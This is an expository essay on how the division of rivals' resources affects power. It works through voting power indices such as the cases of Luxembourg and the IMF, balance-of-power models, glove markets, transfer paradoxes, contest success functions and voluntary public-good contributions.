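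The holder of 69.25 per cent can win with the holder of 1 per cent, because together they have 70.25, or with the holder of 29.25 per cent. It can't win with only the five smallest voters, who bring it to 69.75, and nobody can win without it. The pattern is the same as with 50, 30 and 20, so the holder of 1 per cent has a Banzhaf index of 1/5, as much as the holder of 29.25 per cent.

The construction works for a first voter with any fraction *w* of the votes, however small. Suppose a decision needs more than a fraction *d* of the votes, and the smallest voters share a fraction δ that is less than *w*. The second voter has *d* − *w*/2 − δ/2 and the third has 1 − *d* − *w*/2 − δ/2. The first and second voters together have *d* + (*w* − δ)/2, which is enough to win because δ is less than *w*.

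Because the Banzhaf indices add up to 1, the weakest voter in a body of six can have an index of at most 1/6. Rearranging the other voters' holdings can raise that voter's index to at least 1/5. The arrangement works for any positive number of votes, so we can also take some votes away from the weakest voter and still leave it with more power than before.

The same arrangement guarantees only 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index, so that version of the proof needs seven voters, the weakest of whom has at most 1/7. Under simple majority, four voters are enough on either index. The weakest of the four has at most 1/4 of the power, but this can rise to 1/3 if its rivals' holdings are redistributed so that two large voters have nearly equal holdings and each can complete a majority with its help.

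These arrangements are extreme, and Fischer and Schotter acknowledge that their proof does not show how small a redistribution would be enough. They therefore ran simulations. In each trial they drew two distributions of votes independently at random and checked whether any voter had fewer votes but more power in the second. With three voters and simple majority, the exact probability is 1/16, and they found 617 cases in 10,000 trials. With six voters and simple majority, the frequency was about 30 per cent. The frequency rose with the number of voters over the small range they tried and was lowest when a decision needed about 70 per cent of the votes.

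The 30 per cent figure does not estimate how often a real reform will misfire, because the two distributions in each trial are unrelated, whereas reformers usually adjust the existing votes. The figure also counts every trial in which at least one of the six voters is affected.

When a change in the distribution of votes gives a voter fewer votes but more power, reversing it gives that voter more votes but less power. The reverse paradox is therefore just as common in the simulations, but it cannot occur from some starting distributions. For example, if a decision needs more than 80 per cent of the votes and five voters have 20 per cent each, every voter has a veto. Each has an index of 1/5, and nobody can lose power by receiving more votes.

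### Luxembourg and the International Monetary Fund

The best-known real case is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Under the original rules, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every state except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, so any coalition of the others had either at least 12 votes or at most 10, and Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome.

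Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. Luxembourg then had two votes out of 58, so its share fell from about 5.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. A decision needed 41 votes, and the four largest states had 40 between them. If only those four supported a proposal, Luxembourg could give them the majority they needed. As Fischer and Schotter report, Steven Brams and Paul Affuso found in 1976 that Luxembourg's power had risen on several indices. They called this the paradox of new members. It is closely related to the paradox of redistribution, since we can think of a new member as a voter whose votes rise from zero.

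Luxembourg lacked power before 1973 only when the Council used weighted voting on a proposal from the European Commission. When a decision required unanimity, Luxembourg had a veto like every other member. The case shows that a member can gain power as its share of the votes falls, but it does not isolate the effect of dividing a fixed total differently, because the enlargement also changed the quota and the total number of votes.

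A reallocation of votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) affected more countries. Fischer and Schotter cite work by Schotter and J. Dreyer, who found that 38 members lost voting weight but gained power on the Banzhaf index, contrary to the planners' intentions. The IMF raised its required majority from 80 to 85 per cent at the same time, which complicates the comparison.

Fischer and Schotter correctly reply that the paradox can occur without any change in the quota, as the 55, 35 and 10 example shows. But this does not show how many of the 38 countries would have gained if the quota had stayed at 80 per cent, since a higher quota can by itself make a small member pivotal.

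### States that no winning coalition needs

The same reasoning can apply to war if a coalition can be strong enough to defeat everyone else. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the theory further in a 1989 book. In the basic model, a coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources, and a state's survival depends on whether it can turn at least one losing coalition into a winning one.

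Suppose three states have 45, 45 and 10 units of resources, and the two larger ones threaten to divide the smallest between them. The smallest can give five units to one of them, which leaves 50, 45 and 5. The state with 50 is now safe, because the other two together can only equal it. It also has little to gain from attacking again, because no partner would join an attack that gave it more than half the resources and the power to defeat that partner next. The state with 45 cannot win without the help of the state with 50, so the smallest state survives with half its original resources.

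A state with 10 units has no such defence against three states with 30 units each. Any two of its rivals together have 60 units and can divide its territory without help. It would have to give one of them 20 units to bring that state up to 50, but it has only 10. No winning coalition needs it, even though its own resources and its rivals' total are the same as before.

Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resources are stable if the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others. In the first of these cases, the system was stable but resources were not, because the state with 10 units kept its sovereignty by giving up five of them, which changed the distribution.

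In this model, a state's survival depends on whether it is ever pivotal, whereas a voting index measures how often it is pivotal. A state with 20 per cent of the world's resources is never pivotal against one rival with 80 per cent, but it is pivotal against eight rivals with 10 per cent each if four or five of them join it. It is therefore safe in the second case, although its Shapley–Shubik index is only 2/9.

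The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The basic model assumes that resources can be measured on a common scale, which Baldwin doubted for political resources, and that the stronger side always wins. The 1989 book adds losses from war, geography, economic growth and preventive war, all of which affect whether an attack is worthwhile. The conclusion also depends on which coalitions will form. If some coalition always defends a threatened state, even a state that no winning coalition needs can keep its resources.

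### Whether the results depend on the choice of index

Someone who distrusts power indices might suspect that these results come from the formulas and not from anything about power. The two indices do sometimes disagree. In a four-voter example from Fischer and Schotter, only the Banzhaf index shows a paradox. When one voter's share falls from 20.2 to 18.7 per cent, that voter's Banzhaf index rises from 1/6 to 1/5, while the Shapley–Shubik index stays at 1/6.

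The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices can also give very different values for the same agent's power. Leech compared two British companies in which the largest shareholder had about 22 per cent of the shares. The second-largest holding was 3.5 per cent in Sun Life, but almost as large as the largest in Liberty. The largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28 in Sun Life and 0.25 in Liberty. Its Banzhaf index was 0.98 in Sun Life and 0.20 in Liberty, assuming the small holdings missing from the data were as concentrated as possible. Leech thinks the Banzhaf figures fit what is known about control of companies much better.

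The choice of index depends partly on what the winners get. Felsenthal and Machover, whose work Leech discusses, distinguish power as a share in a prize from power as influence over a decision. The Shapley–Shubik index suits a prize, such as ministries that the parties in a governing coalition divide among themselves. The Banzhaf index suits a decision that has the same consequences for everyone, regardless of who voted for it. The sociologist James Coleman argued in 1971 that most votes are of the second kind. A legislature that passes a bill does not usually have a fixed amount of benefits to divide among the bill's supporters.

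Coleman also objected that the Shapley–Shubik formula gives different weights to coalitions of different sizes. With five voters, a coalition of two others adds 1/30 to a pivotal voter's index, while a coalition of four others adds 1/5. Size seems irrelevant if the question is only whether the voter can change the result.

But the basic claim about division holds for any index that is zero for a voter who is never pivotal and positive for a voter who sometimes is. The holder of 30 votes can never affect the result against one holder of 70, but sometimes can against two holders of 35, so such an index must rise when the 70 votes are split. A similar argument applies to Luxembourg, which went from never being pivotal to sometimes being pivotal. Fischer and Schotter also cite a proof by Joseph Raanan that the paradox of new members arises for any index that satisfies four axioms they consider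 reasonable.

Some researchers have found the paradox without using an index. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, and Lin, in *The paradox of new members in the Council of Ministers*, analyse models in which members bargain. Lin finds that the paradox occurs in the leading model of legislative bargaining. A majority of existing members may favour enlargement even when they are bargaining over a fixed budget that they must share with the newcomers.

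These arguments do not show that a priori power predicts particular votes. *Voting Power* accepts that a priori power may be of little help with that, and recommends it for comparing the roles that rules give different agents and for identifying who gains or loses when the rules change.

### Whether the results depend on all-or-nothing decisions

A stronger objection is that all these examples have a sharp threshold. In the company, a coalition has no control until it reaches 51 votes, which give it full control, so a small transfer between rivals can suddenly make someone's votes useful or useless.

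The division of rivals' votes affects the Shapley–Shubik index only because the quota is fixed. Suppose instead that the quota is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. An agent with 30 of the 100 votes raises a coalition's total by 30 when it joins, so it is pivotal for exactly 30 of the 100 possible quotas. If the coalition already has 40 votes, for example, the agent is pivotal for every quota from 41 to 70. Its average index is therefore 30/100, whether one person or seventy people have the other votes.

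This limits the view but does not refute it, because companies, councils and legislatures do have particular quotas. A shareholder's power in a majority vote depends on the majority rule, whatever its average power would be across many different rules.

Lin's result shows that prizes need not be all-or-nothing, since a budget can be divided into shares of any size. But there is still a threshold, because the bargainers need a set number of votes to pass a proposal. The balance-of-power model also has a threshold, at half of all resources. If a coalition's prospects in war instead rose in proportion to its resources, a state with 10 units would add the same amount to any coalition it joined, so its value as an ally would be the same whether its rivals were two states with 45 units each or three with 30 each.

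## The view that a resource is worth what others will give up for it

A market has no quota, so a baker with 30 per cent of a town's bread can sell it loaf by loaf without first joining a coalition that controls more than half the town's supply. The baker still has some power over customers, which depends on how badly they want bread and where else they can get it.

### Power as dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship and not to either person in it. He considered the statement "X has power" empty unless we specify over whom. He left possessions such as wealth out of his general theory because what gives someone power in one relationship may be useless in another. Baldwin later made a similar objection to counting states' resources.

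Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and claimed that it equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants what A controls, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. The more B must give up to go elsewhere, the more B depends on A. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to empirical research.

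In one of Emerson's examples, two children are each other's only playmates and have equal power. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with the first child but not the second. The second child has the same toys and the same wish to play as before, but the first now has an alternative. Emerson predicts that the first child will gradually dominate the second.

The way resources are divided among other suppliers also matters, because it affects how many alternatives a buyer or borrower has. Suppose a bank has 30 million to lend, the town's other lenders have 70 million between them, and a builder needs 5 million. If one other lender has all 70 million, the builder has one alternative to the bank. If fourteen lenders have 5 million each, the builder has fourteen alternatives, and the bank has less power over the builder. If seventy lenders have 1 million each, the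 builder would have to arrange five loans at once to avoid borrowing from the bank, so the bank may regain some of its power.

Emerson argues that the weaker party can also change the relationship. Besides wanting less, it can find alternatives, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or form a coalition. If the second and third children become friends, each has an alternative to the first child. The first child loses its alternative if the other two insist on dealing with it as a pair. Emerson thought workers take away an employer's alternatives in the same way when they form a union.

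### The glove market

The glove market, a standard classroom example in game theory, illustrates this kind of dependence numerically. One person has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. A coalition is worth the number of complete pairs it can make, so a glove without a partner is worth nothing.

The Shapley value is one measure of a player's power. It is the average amount the player adds to a coalition when players join in random order. Suppose one player has a left glove, two others have a right glove each, and only a pair is worth anything, with a value of 1. The player with the left glove completes a pair unless they join first, so they add 1 in four of the six possible orders and have a Shapley value of 2/3. Each player with a right glove adds 1 only when they join after the left glove but before the other right glove, which happens in one order out of six, so each has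 a value of 1/6. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the same calculation to voting.

Now suppose that one person has both right gloves. There are now two players, and whichever joins second completes the pair, so each has a value of 1/2. The market still contains one left glove and two right gloves, but the value of the left glove's holder has fallen by a quarter, from 2/3 to 1/2. The holders of the right gloves had a combined value of 1/3 when there were two of them, and the single holder has 1/2, as Emerson's account of coalitions would suggest.

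The left glove's holder gains value gradually as the right gloves are spread among more owners. If *n* separate people have right gloves, the holder of the left glove adds nothing only when they join first, which happens in 1/(*n* + 1) of the possible orders, so their value is *n*/(*n* + 1). With six right gloves, that value is 1/2 if there is one owner, 2/3 if there are two, 3/4 if there are three and 6/7 if there are six. It makes no difference whether two owners have three gloves each or five and one, because only one right glove is useful.

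The core gives a more extreme answer. It is the set of divisions of the total that no coalition could improve on for its members by acting alone. Suppose the holder of the left glove gets 0.9 and one holder of a right glove gets 0.1. The other holder of a right glove, who gets nothing, can offer to make a pair in return for 0.05, which would leave both of them better off. A similar offer is possible whenever either holder of a right glove gets anything, so the core contains only the division in which the holder of the left glove gets everything.

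If one person has both right gloves, nobody can make a competing offer. Neither player can get anything alone, so the core allows any split, including one that gives everything to either player. Apartsin and Holzman (2003) give this market as an example in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games* and credit it to Guillermo Owen.

It also matters who owns which combination of gloves. A person with one right glove has a Shapley value of 1/6 if one rival has a left glove and another has a right glove. If a single rival has both of those gloves, the person's value falls to zero, because that rival already has a complete pair.

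### When throwing goods away pays

Economists usually analyse larger markets by looking for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which demand for every good equals its supply when everyone buys the best bundle they can afford. Each trader takes the prices as given, so a resource is worth whatever it will buy at those prices.

In the glove market, competitive prices make whichever kind of glove is in excess worthless. Apartsin and Holzman note that with one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove earns the full value of a pair, which is 1, even if one person owns both right gloves. That person might therefore gain by burning one, because one glove of each kind would remain and any split of the 1 would be a possible competitive outcome.

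Aumann and Peleg (1974), in *A note on Gale's example*, found a similar effect with ordinary divisible goods. In the version in Wikipedia's *Throw away paradox*, Alice has 20 units of good *x* and Bob has 10 units of good *y*. At the competitive price, Alice sells 16 units of *x* for 2 of *y*, which leaves her with 4 of *x* and 2 of *y*. If she throws away 10 units of *x* before trading, and both traders value the two goods in the same way, she ends up with 5 units of each, which is more of both goods than if she had kept everything.

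This happens because the price of *x* falls steeply when *x* is plentiful. Both outcomes fit traders who each have the utility function −1/*x*² − 1/*y*². One unit of *y* then costs (*X*/*Y*)³ units of *x*, where *X* and *Y* are the total supplies. The price of *y* is therefore 2³ = 8 units of *x* if Alice brings all 20 units to market, and 1 unit if she brings 10.

This does not quite show that Alice has less power with 20 units than with 10. If she can leave 10 units in her barn and convince Bob that they will stay there, she has every option she would have with only 10. The extra units hurt her only if she takes the price as given and offers all she would like to sell at that price.

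### The transfer paradox

More surprisingly, an agent can gain by giving goods to someone else, even though the goods stay in the economy and the recipient can use them. *The Transfer Paradox* (Kang and Rasmusen, 2016) traces the phrase "transfer problem" to a 1929 debate between John Maynard Keynes and Bertil Ohlin about Germany's reparations after the First World War. In 1936 Wassily Leontief gave the first rigorous example of a donor that gains.

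Kang and Rasmusen give an example with three countries that trade apples and butter. Each country wants the two goods in a fixed ratio, so we can measure how well off it is by the amount of butter it consumes.

| Country | Starts with | Apples wanted per unit of butter | Butter consumed before the gift | Butter consumed after the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 100 apples | 1 | 33⅓ | 40 |
| Recipient | 100 butter | 2 | 50 | 40 |
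| Third country | 100 apples | 4 | 16⅔ | 20 |

At first, a unit of butter trades for 2 apples. The donor eats one apple with each unit of butter, so each unit it consumes uses up 3 apples, and its 100 apples are enough for 33⅓ units. The donor then gives the recipient 20 apples.

If the price stayed at 2, the donor could afford only 26⅔ units of butter after the gift, and the recipient could afford 55. But the donor spends a larger share of its income on butter than the recipient does, so total demand for butter would fall from 100 to 98⅓. Some butter would be left unsold, and its price would start to fall.

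A lower price of butter makes the recipient poorer, because it sells butter. When the price falls to 1.6 apples, the recipient can afford exactly 50 units, the same as before the gift. The donor can afford only 30.8 units. The third country gains from the cheaper butter, but it spends most of the gain on apples and buys only 17.9 units of butter. About 1.4 units are still unsold, so the price has to fall further.

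The market clears when one unit of butter trades for 1 apple. The donor now has 80 apples, keeps 40 and trades the other 40 for 40 units of butter. Before the gift, it had to trade 66⅔ apples for 33⅓ units. The recipient has 20 more apples than it started with but is worse off because its butter has lost half its value.

The third country is a direct case of the fixed-total test. It has 100 apples throughout, and the other two together always have 100 apples and 100 units of butter. Yet the third country's consumption rises by a fifth when 20 apples pass between the other two.

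A gift can also benefit both the donor and the recipient at a third trader's expense, as in an example David Gale published in 1974. In Kang and Rasmusen's version, two countries have 100 apples each and a third has 200 units of butter. One apple-owning country gives the other 20 apples, and the price of butter falls by half. The donor's butter consumption rises from 80 to 106⅔ and the recipient's from 20 to 26⅔, while the third country's falls from 100 to 66⅔.

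### How special the transfer paradox is

Paul Samuelson replied to Leontief that a donor could gain only at an unstable equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if market pressure corrects small changes in price. For example, a slightly higher price of butter should leave some butter unsold, which pushes the price back down. At an unstable equilibrium, a slightly higher price creates a shortage, which pushes the price up further, so we would not expect a real market to stay there.

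In *The transfer problem*, Balasko (2014) proves a version of Samuelson's conjecture for two traders and any number of goods. He gives each equilibrium an index of +1 or −1, calculated from how excess demand responds to prices. A trader can gain by making a small gift if and only if the index is −1, and every equilibrium with that index is unstable.

The indices of an economy's equilibria add up to +1. An economy with only one equilibrium therefore has no transfer paradox, and an economy with an equilibrium of index −1 must have at least three equilibria. Balasko also shows that the paradox requires a large volume of trade.

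Kang and Rasmusen illustrate this with two countries, one with 50 apples and the other with 40 units of butter, whose market has three equilibria. If the country with apples gives away half an apple, its utility rises from 132.3 to 136.5 at the middle equilibrium, which is unstable. At the other two, which are stable, the gift makes the donor worse off. A donor could still gain if its gift made the market jump from one stable equilibrium to another, but an announcement alone might have had the same effect.

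Samuelson's reply does not cover three or more traders. Each three-country example above has a single, stable equilibrium and depends on differences in taste. If all the countries wanted apples and butter in the same ratio, moving apples between them would leave total demand and prices unchanged. Rao, in *On the transfer and advantageous reallocation paradoxes*, derives general conditions for the paradox, which involve the traders' tastes and what each buys and sells.

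The examples also assume that nobody substitutes one good for the other. If people replaced some of their apples with butter as butter became cheaper, the surplus would disappear sooner and the price would not fall as far. Kang and Rasmusen call the circumstances of the two-country paradox "somewhat peculiar" and think the three-country version is more plausible. Kamei (2021), in *Transfer Paradox in a General Equilibrium Economy*, set up a three-trader market in a laboratory, with holdings and payoffs chosen to produce the paradox, and found that donors benefited from the transfer. This suggests that people's trading can produce the predicted price change, but it does not show that real economies often have the necessary tastes and holdings.

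Even when an agent would gain by giving resources away, it can get the same effect by giving up fewer of them if it can influence prices. In another of Kang and Rasmusen's examples, a country can lower the price of butter by giving away 11.75 apples, but it could lower the price just as much by destroying 3.7. They also cite a proof by Jagdish Bhagwati, Richard Brecher and Tatsuo Hatta that the paradox disappears if countries set their best tariffs against one another.

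### Monopolies that do worse than competitors

The core does not always give a monopolist at least as much as it would give many competing owners of the same goods, though it should if people gain power by uniting against those they trade with. Apartsin and Holzman discuss a market, first described by Andrew Postlewaite and Robert Rosenthal, in which two traders have two left gloves each and three traders have one right glove each.

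These gloves make three pairs, and in the core each holder of a right glove gets 1 and the holders of left gloves get nothing. If the two holders of left gloves got anything, the one who got less could leave with the two holders of right gloves who got the least. Those three could make two pairs, worth more than the three were getting in total.

Suppose the three holders of right gloves merge. They can no longer withdraw two right gloves without the third, so they lose that threat. The merged owner can make only two pairs with one holder of left gloves and needs the other to make the third pair. Each holder of left gloves can therefore claim up to 1, and the merged owner's share in the core can be anything from 1 to 3. The three owners were sure of 3 in total when they were separate, so merging cannot gain them anything and may leave them with less.

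Michael Maschler thought the core's treatment of the separate owners was the implausible part. If either holder of left gloves withdrew, the remaining traders could make only two pairs instead of three, so that holder is unlikely to accept nothing. He preferred the bargaining set, which rules out a division only if one trader has an objection to it that another cannot answer with a counter-proposal. In this market, the bargaining set lets the two holders of left gloves get anything from 0 to 3 between them. On that view, the separate owners of right gloves were not guaranteed 3, so it is no longer clear that merging hurts them.

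Robert Aumann found the same problem in larger markets in 1973. *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) describes the markets he considered, in which a monopolist owns all of one good and faces a mass of tiny traders who own the other. He gave three examples in which the core contains outcomes worse for the monopolist than competitive equilibrium, and called such monopolies disadvantageous.

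Competitive equilibrium is a natural comparison because *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) had shown that when every trader is negligibly small, the core contains only competitive outcomes. The examples therefore compare one owner of a good with a great many owners who together own the same amount.

Aumann found the examples counterintuitive. In the classical theory, a monopolist sets the price that suits it best and small traders buy what they want at that price. The monopolist could choose the competitive price, so it cannot do worse than under competition. The core involves no price-setting, and Aumann acknowledged that it fails to show the monopolist's power.

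Later work suggests that the result depends on special conditions and on the use of the core:

- *The traders' preferences.* *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) considers a single monopolist and one type of small trader. It proves that every core outcome is at least as good for the monopolist as some competitive outcome, provided that the small traders all have the same homogeneous preferences or that the outcome treats them all equally. Without these conditions the result can fail.
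- *The range of the core.* Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (1999) note that in most monopolies the core is wide enough to include competitive outcomes as well as ones that reflect monopoly power. A bad outcome in the core is therefore only one of the possibilities.
- *The way the monopolist trades.* Busetto and colleagues analyse a monopolist that chooses how much of its good to offer, after which the price adjusts until the small traders want to buy that amount. They prove that this monopolist never does worse than in competitive equilibrium.

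Replacing the core with the Shapley value does not entirely remove the problem. Gardner reports in *Shapley Value And Disadvantageous Monopoly* that earlier examples suggested monopoly always raises the Shapley value, but finds that it need not do so in more general cases.

### How wants change the value of the same holdings

In the glove market where one trader has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the left glove's owner has a Shapley value of 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. These are also the Shapley–Shubik indices of three voters with 50, 30 and 20 votes, because in both cases one player needs either of the other two. Unlike a coalition of voters, which either wins or loses, a coalition of traders can be worth any amount.

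Suppose one of the right gloves is worn, so that a pair made with it is worth *q*, a number between 0 and 1. The holder of the left glove adds 1 in three of the six orders, *q* in one order and nothing in the other two, so their Shapley value is (3 + *q*)/6. This falls smoothly from 2/3, when the worn glove is as good as the other right glove, to 1/2, when it is useless. In the core, the holder of the left glove gets at least *q*, because they could make a pair with the worn glove instead.

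In Emerson's terms, *q* measures how good the alternative is, which may depend on taste rather than on the gloves' condition. The second right glove may be in perfect condition but in a colour that the holder of the left glove dislikes. If the holder comes to like that colour, their power rises, although everyone has the same gloves as before. To calculate anyone's power in this market, we therefore need to know how much each pair is worth to the people who might make it, as well as who owns which gloves.

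## When only the rivals' total matters and when its division does too

Someone with 30 of 100 raffle tickets has the same chance of winning however many people hold the other 70. But someone with 30 of 100 votes can be powerless against one rival who holds the other 70, and nearly all-powerful against seventy rivals with one vote each. Economic models of contests, markets and voluntary contributions include cases of both kinds, and they are simple enough that we can see why the cases differ.

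### Contests for a prize

In a contest, agents use resources to improve their chances of winning a prize, as in a lawsuit, an election campaign or a war. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for these chances. If an agent commits *r* and its rivals commit *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, the agent's chance of winning is:

*p* = *r*ᵐ/(*r*ᵐ + *r*₁ᵐ + *r*₂ᵐ + … + *r*ₙᵐ)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that *p* can also stand for a share of the prize. The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in resources affects the outcome. In a raffle, *m* = 1. As *m* grows, the largest force becomes more likely to win, and in the limit it always wins. As *m* approaches zero, the chances of all participants become nearly equal.

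Suppose the agent has 30 units, its rivals have 70 between them, and everyone commits all they have. The agent's chances are:

| Rivals' resources | *m* = 1/2 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rival with 70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| two rivals with 35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| seven rivals with 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| seventy rivals with 1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

When *m* = 2, one rival with 70 units adds 70² = 4,900 to the denominator, while seven rivals with 10 units each add only 7 × 10² = 700. The same 70 units count for more when one rival has them all because squaring is a convex function, meaning that each extra unit adds more than the last. A rival's tenth unit adds 19 to the sum, and its seventieth adds 139.

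When *m* = 1/2, each additional unit a rival holds instead adds less to the sum than the one before. One rival with 70 units adds about 8.4, while seven rivals with 10 units apiece add about 22.1 in total. Every unit adds the same amount only when *m* = 1, so that is the only exponent for which the division never matters.

The rivals in this formula compete with one another as well as with the agent. When *m* = 2, the seven small rivals have a combined chance of 0.44, but they would have 0.84 if they pooled their resources. The agent's chance of 0.56 therefore depends on the rivals not pooling. When *m* = 1/2, pooling would reduce their combined chance from 0.80 to 0.60.

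*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives formulas of this kind from general conditions. The main condition is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which roughly means that a third contestant does not affect the relative chances of the other two. Under these conditions, each agent has a score that depends on its effort, and its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

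Tullock's version, in which the score is *r*ᵐ, requires a further condition that *New contest success functions* (2014) calls scale invariance. If everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, nobody's chance changes, so it does not matter whether we count in dollars or cents. Neither condition determines *m*, so we would have to find it for each kind of contest before we could say whether the division of rivals' resources matters.

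The first condition is also doubtful in some contests. If two election candidates appeal to the same voters and one withdraws, the other will probably benefit more than anyone else.

Hirshleifer considers another formula, in which an agent's score is *e*ᵏʳ and its chance depends on the differences between its resources and its rivals'. He gives two reasons for it. First, in Tullock's formula, an agent that commits nothing loses everything to a rival that commits anything, but a country that surrenders without fighting may keep something. Second, the most valuable reinforcements in battle are those that turn a slightly smaller army into a slightly larger one. The difference formula fits this pattern, while in Tullock's, returns stop increasing before the agent's resources equal its rival's.

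With *k* = 0.04, the agent's chance on the difference formula is 0.17 against one rival with 70 units, 0.29 against two with 35, 0.24 against seven with 10 and 0.04 against seventy with 1. The chance rises at first because the score is a convex function of resources, as it is when *m* = 2. It later falls because even an agent with no resources has a score of *e*⁰ = 1, so each extra rival adds at least 1 to the total, and this eventually outweighs the effect of convexity.

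### When agents choose how much to spend

Contestants can often keep what they do not spend. Hirshleifer assumes that each agent then maximises *Vp* − *C*, where *V* is the value of the prize to that agent and *C* is the amount it spends.

Take Tullock's formula with *m* = 1 and a prize worth 100 to everyone. An agent should keep spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings. If *S* is everyone's total spending, this happens when:

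100(*S* − *C*)/*S*² = 1

The condition is the same for every agent, so if *n* agents each have at least 100(*n* − 1)/*n*² units, they each spend that amount and have equal chances. An agent with 30 units and a single rival with 70 therefore both spend 25 and each have a chance of 1/2, so the rival gains nothing from its other 45 units.

If two rivals share the 70 units, each of the three contestants wants to spend about 22.2 units. The agent's chance is 1/3 whether the rivals have 35 each or 45 and 25. But if they have 60 and 10, the smaller rival has less than it wants to spend, so it spends all 10. The other two contestants then spend about 24.3 each, and the agent's chance rises to 0.41. Against seven rivals with 10 units each, all of whom spend everything, the agent does best by spending about 13.7 and has a chance of only 0.16.

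Even when *m* = 1, the division of rivals' resources can matter if spending is voluntary, because it determines how many rivals take part and which of them run out.

Hirshleifer shows that under the difference formula, when *k* = 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each of two agents, there is an equilibrium in which neither spends anything, so what they own makes no difference. Such an equilibrium is impossible with Tullock's formula, because if nobody else spent anything, the smallest effort would win the whole prize.

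### Prices

In a market, rivals' resources affect an agent through what the rivals buy. In an invented example, A owns one unit of good X, while B and C own ten units of good Y between them. A spends half its wealth on X and half on Y. B spends 0.8 of its wealth on X, and C spends 0.2. All three take prices as given, and their tastes never change.

Let a unit of Y cost 1 and a unit of X cost *p*. A's wealth is then *p*. If B owns *b* units of Y, B's wealth is *b* and C's is 10 − *b*. There is only one unit of X, so total spending on X must equal *p*:

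0.5*p* + 0.8*b* + 0.2(10 − *b*) = *p*

*p* = 4 + 1.2*b*

If B owns nine of the ten units of Y, the price of X is 14.8. If B owns only one, the price is 5.2. A sells half a unit of X either way, but gets 7.4 units of Y for it in the first case and only 2.6 in the second. A's own resources and its rivals' total are the same in both cases.

The price changes because B and C spend different shares of extra wealth on X. If B gives C a unit of Y, B spends 0.8 less on X and C spends only 0.2 more. If B and C both spent half their wealth on X, the gift would leave their combined spending at 5, and the price would be 10 at either split.

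B and C do not need identical tastes for only their total wealth to matter. Suppose B spends half of its wealth on X, while C first buys one unit of Y and then spends half of any remaining wealth on X. They buy different things when they are equally rich, but each spends half of any extra wealth on X. So as long as C has at least one unit of Y, the two spend 4.5 on X between them, and the price is 9 however they divide the ten units.

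The economist W. M. Gorman found the general condition. It uses an agent's indirect utility, which is the highest utility the agent can reach with given wealth at given prices. With utilities on a suitable scale, agent *i*'s indirect utility must have this form:

*v*ᵢ(*p*, *w*) = αᵢ(*p*) + β(*p*)*w*

Here *p* stands for the prices of all goods and *w* for the agent's wealth. The first term can differ between agents, but β, the utility of an extra unit of wealth, must be the same for everyone. At any given prices, all agents then divide an extra unit of wealth among goods in the same way, whether they are rich or poor. Total demand therefore depends only on total wealth, so moving wealth between traders leaves prices unchanged. The three countries that traded apples and butter did not meet this condition because they wanted the two goods in different ratios.

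Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, show that essentially the same condition determines whether traders can pass utility to one another as if it were money. Traders in the glove market can, since they can split the value of a pair however they like. Yet the Shapley value of the left glove's owner still depended on whether one person or two owned the right gloves.

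This is consistent with Gorman's condition, under which the division does not affect competitive prices. The Shapley value changes because a sole owner of the right gloves can refuse to trade and leave the left glove unmatched. If rivals can withhold their goods as a group, the division can matter even when they would all spend extra wealth in the same way.

### Voluntary contributions

A public good, such as a sea wall, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, studied people who divide their incomes between private goods and voluntary contributions to a single public good. He proved that moving income between contributors does not change the total contributed, even if their tastes differ greatly. Someone who gains 10 contributes 10 more, someone who loses 10 contributes 10 less, and everyone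 consumes the same private goods as before.

The proof in Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, is short. Suppose that people contribute a total of *Q*. Each contributor's tastes determine how much private consumption they want at that level of the public good. Call this amount ψᵢ(*Q*). A person with income *m*ᵢ spends ψᵢ(*Q*) on private goods and contributes the rest, *m*ᵢ − ψᵢ(*Q*). If *M* is the contributors' total income, adding up their contributions gives:

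*Q* = *M* − (ψ₁(*Q*) + ψ₂(*Q*) + …)

Individual incomes no longer appear in the equation. Cornes and Hartley assume that people want more of both the private and the public good as they get richer. This ensures that only one value of *Q* solves the equation, so the total depends on *M* and not on how *M* is divided among the contributors.

Suppose the agent has an income of 30 and its rivals have a total of 70. Each person's utility is their private consumption multiplied by *Q*, as in one of Cornes and Hartley's examples. A contributor then wants their private consumption to equal *Q*.

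| Rivals' incomes | Rivals contribute | Agent contributes | Total contributed | Agent's private consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 and 35 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 42 and 28 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 and 20 | 23⅓ | 3⅓ | 26⅔ | 26⅔ |
| 70 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 30 |
| seven rivals with 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

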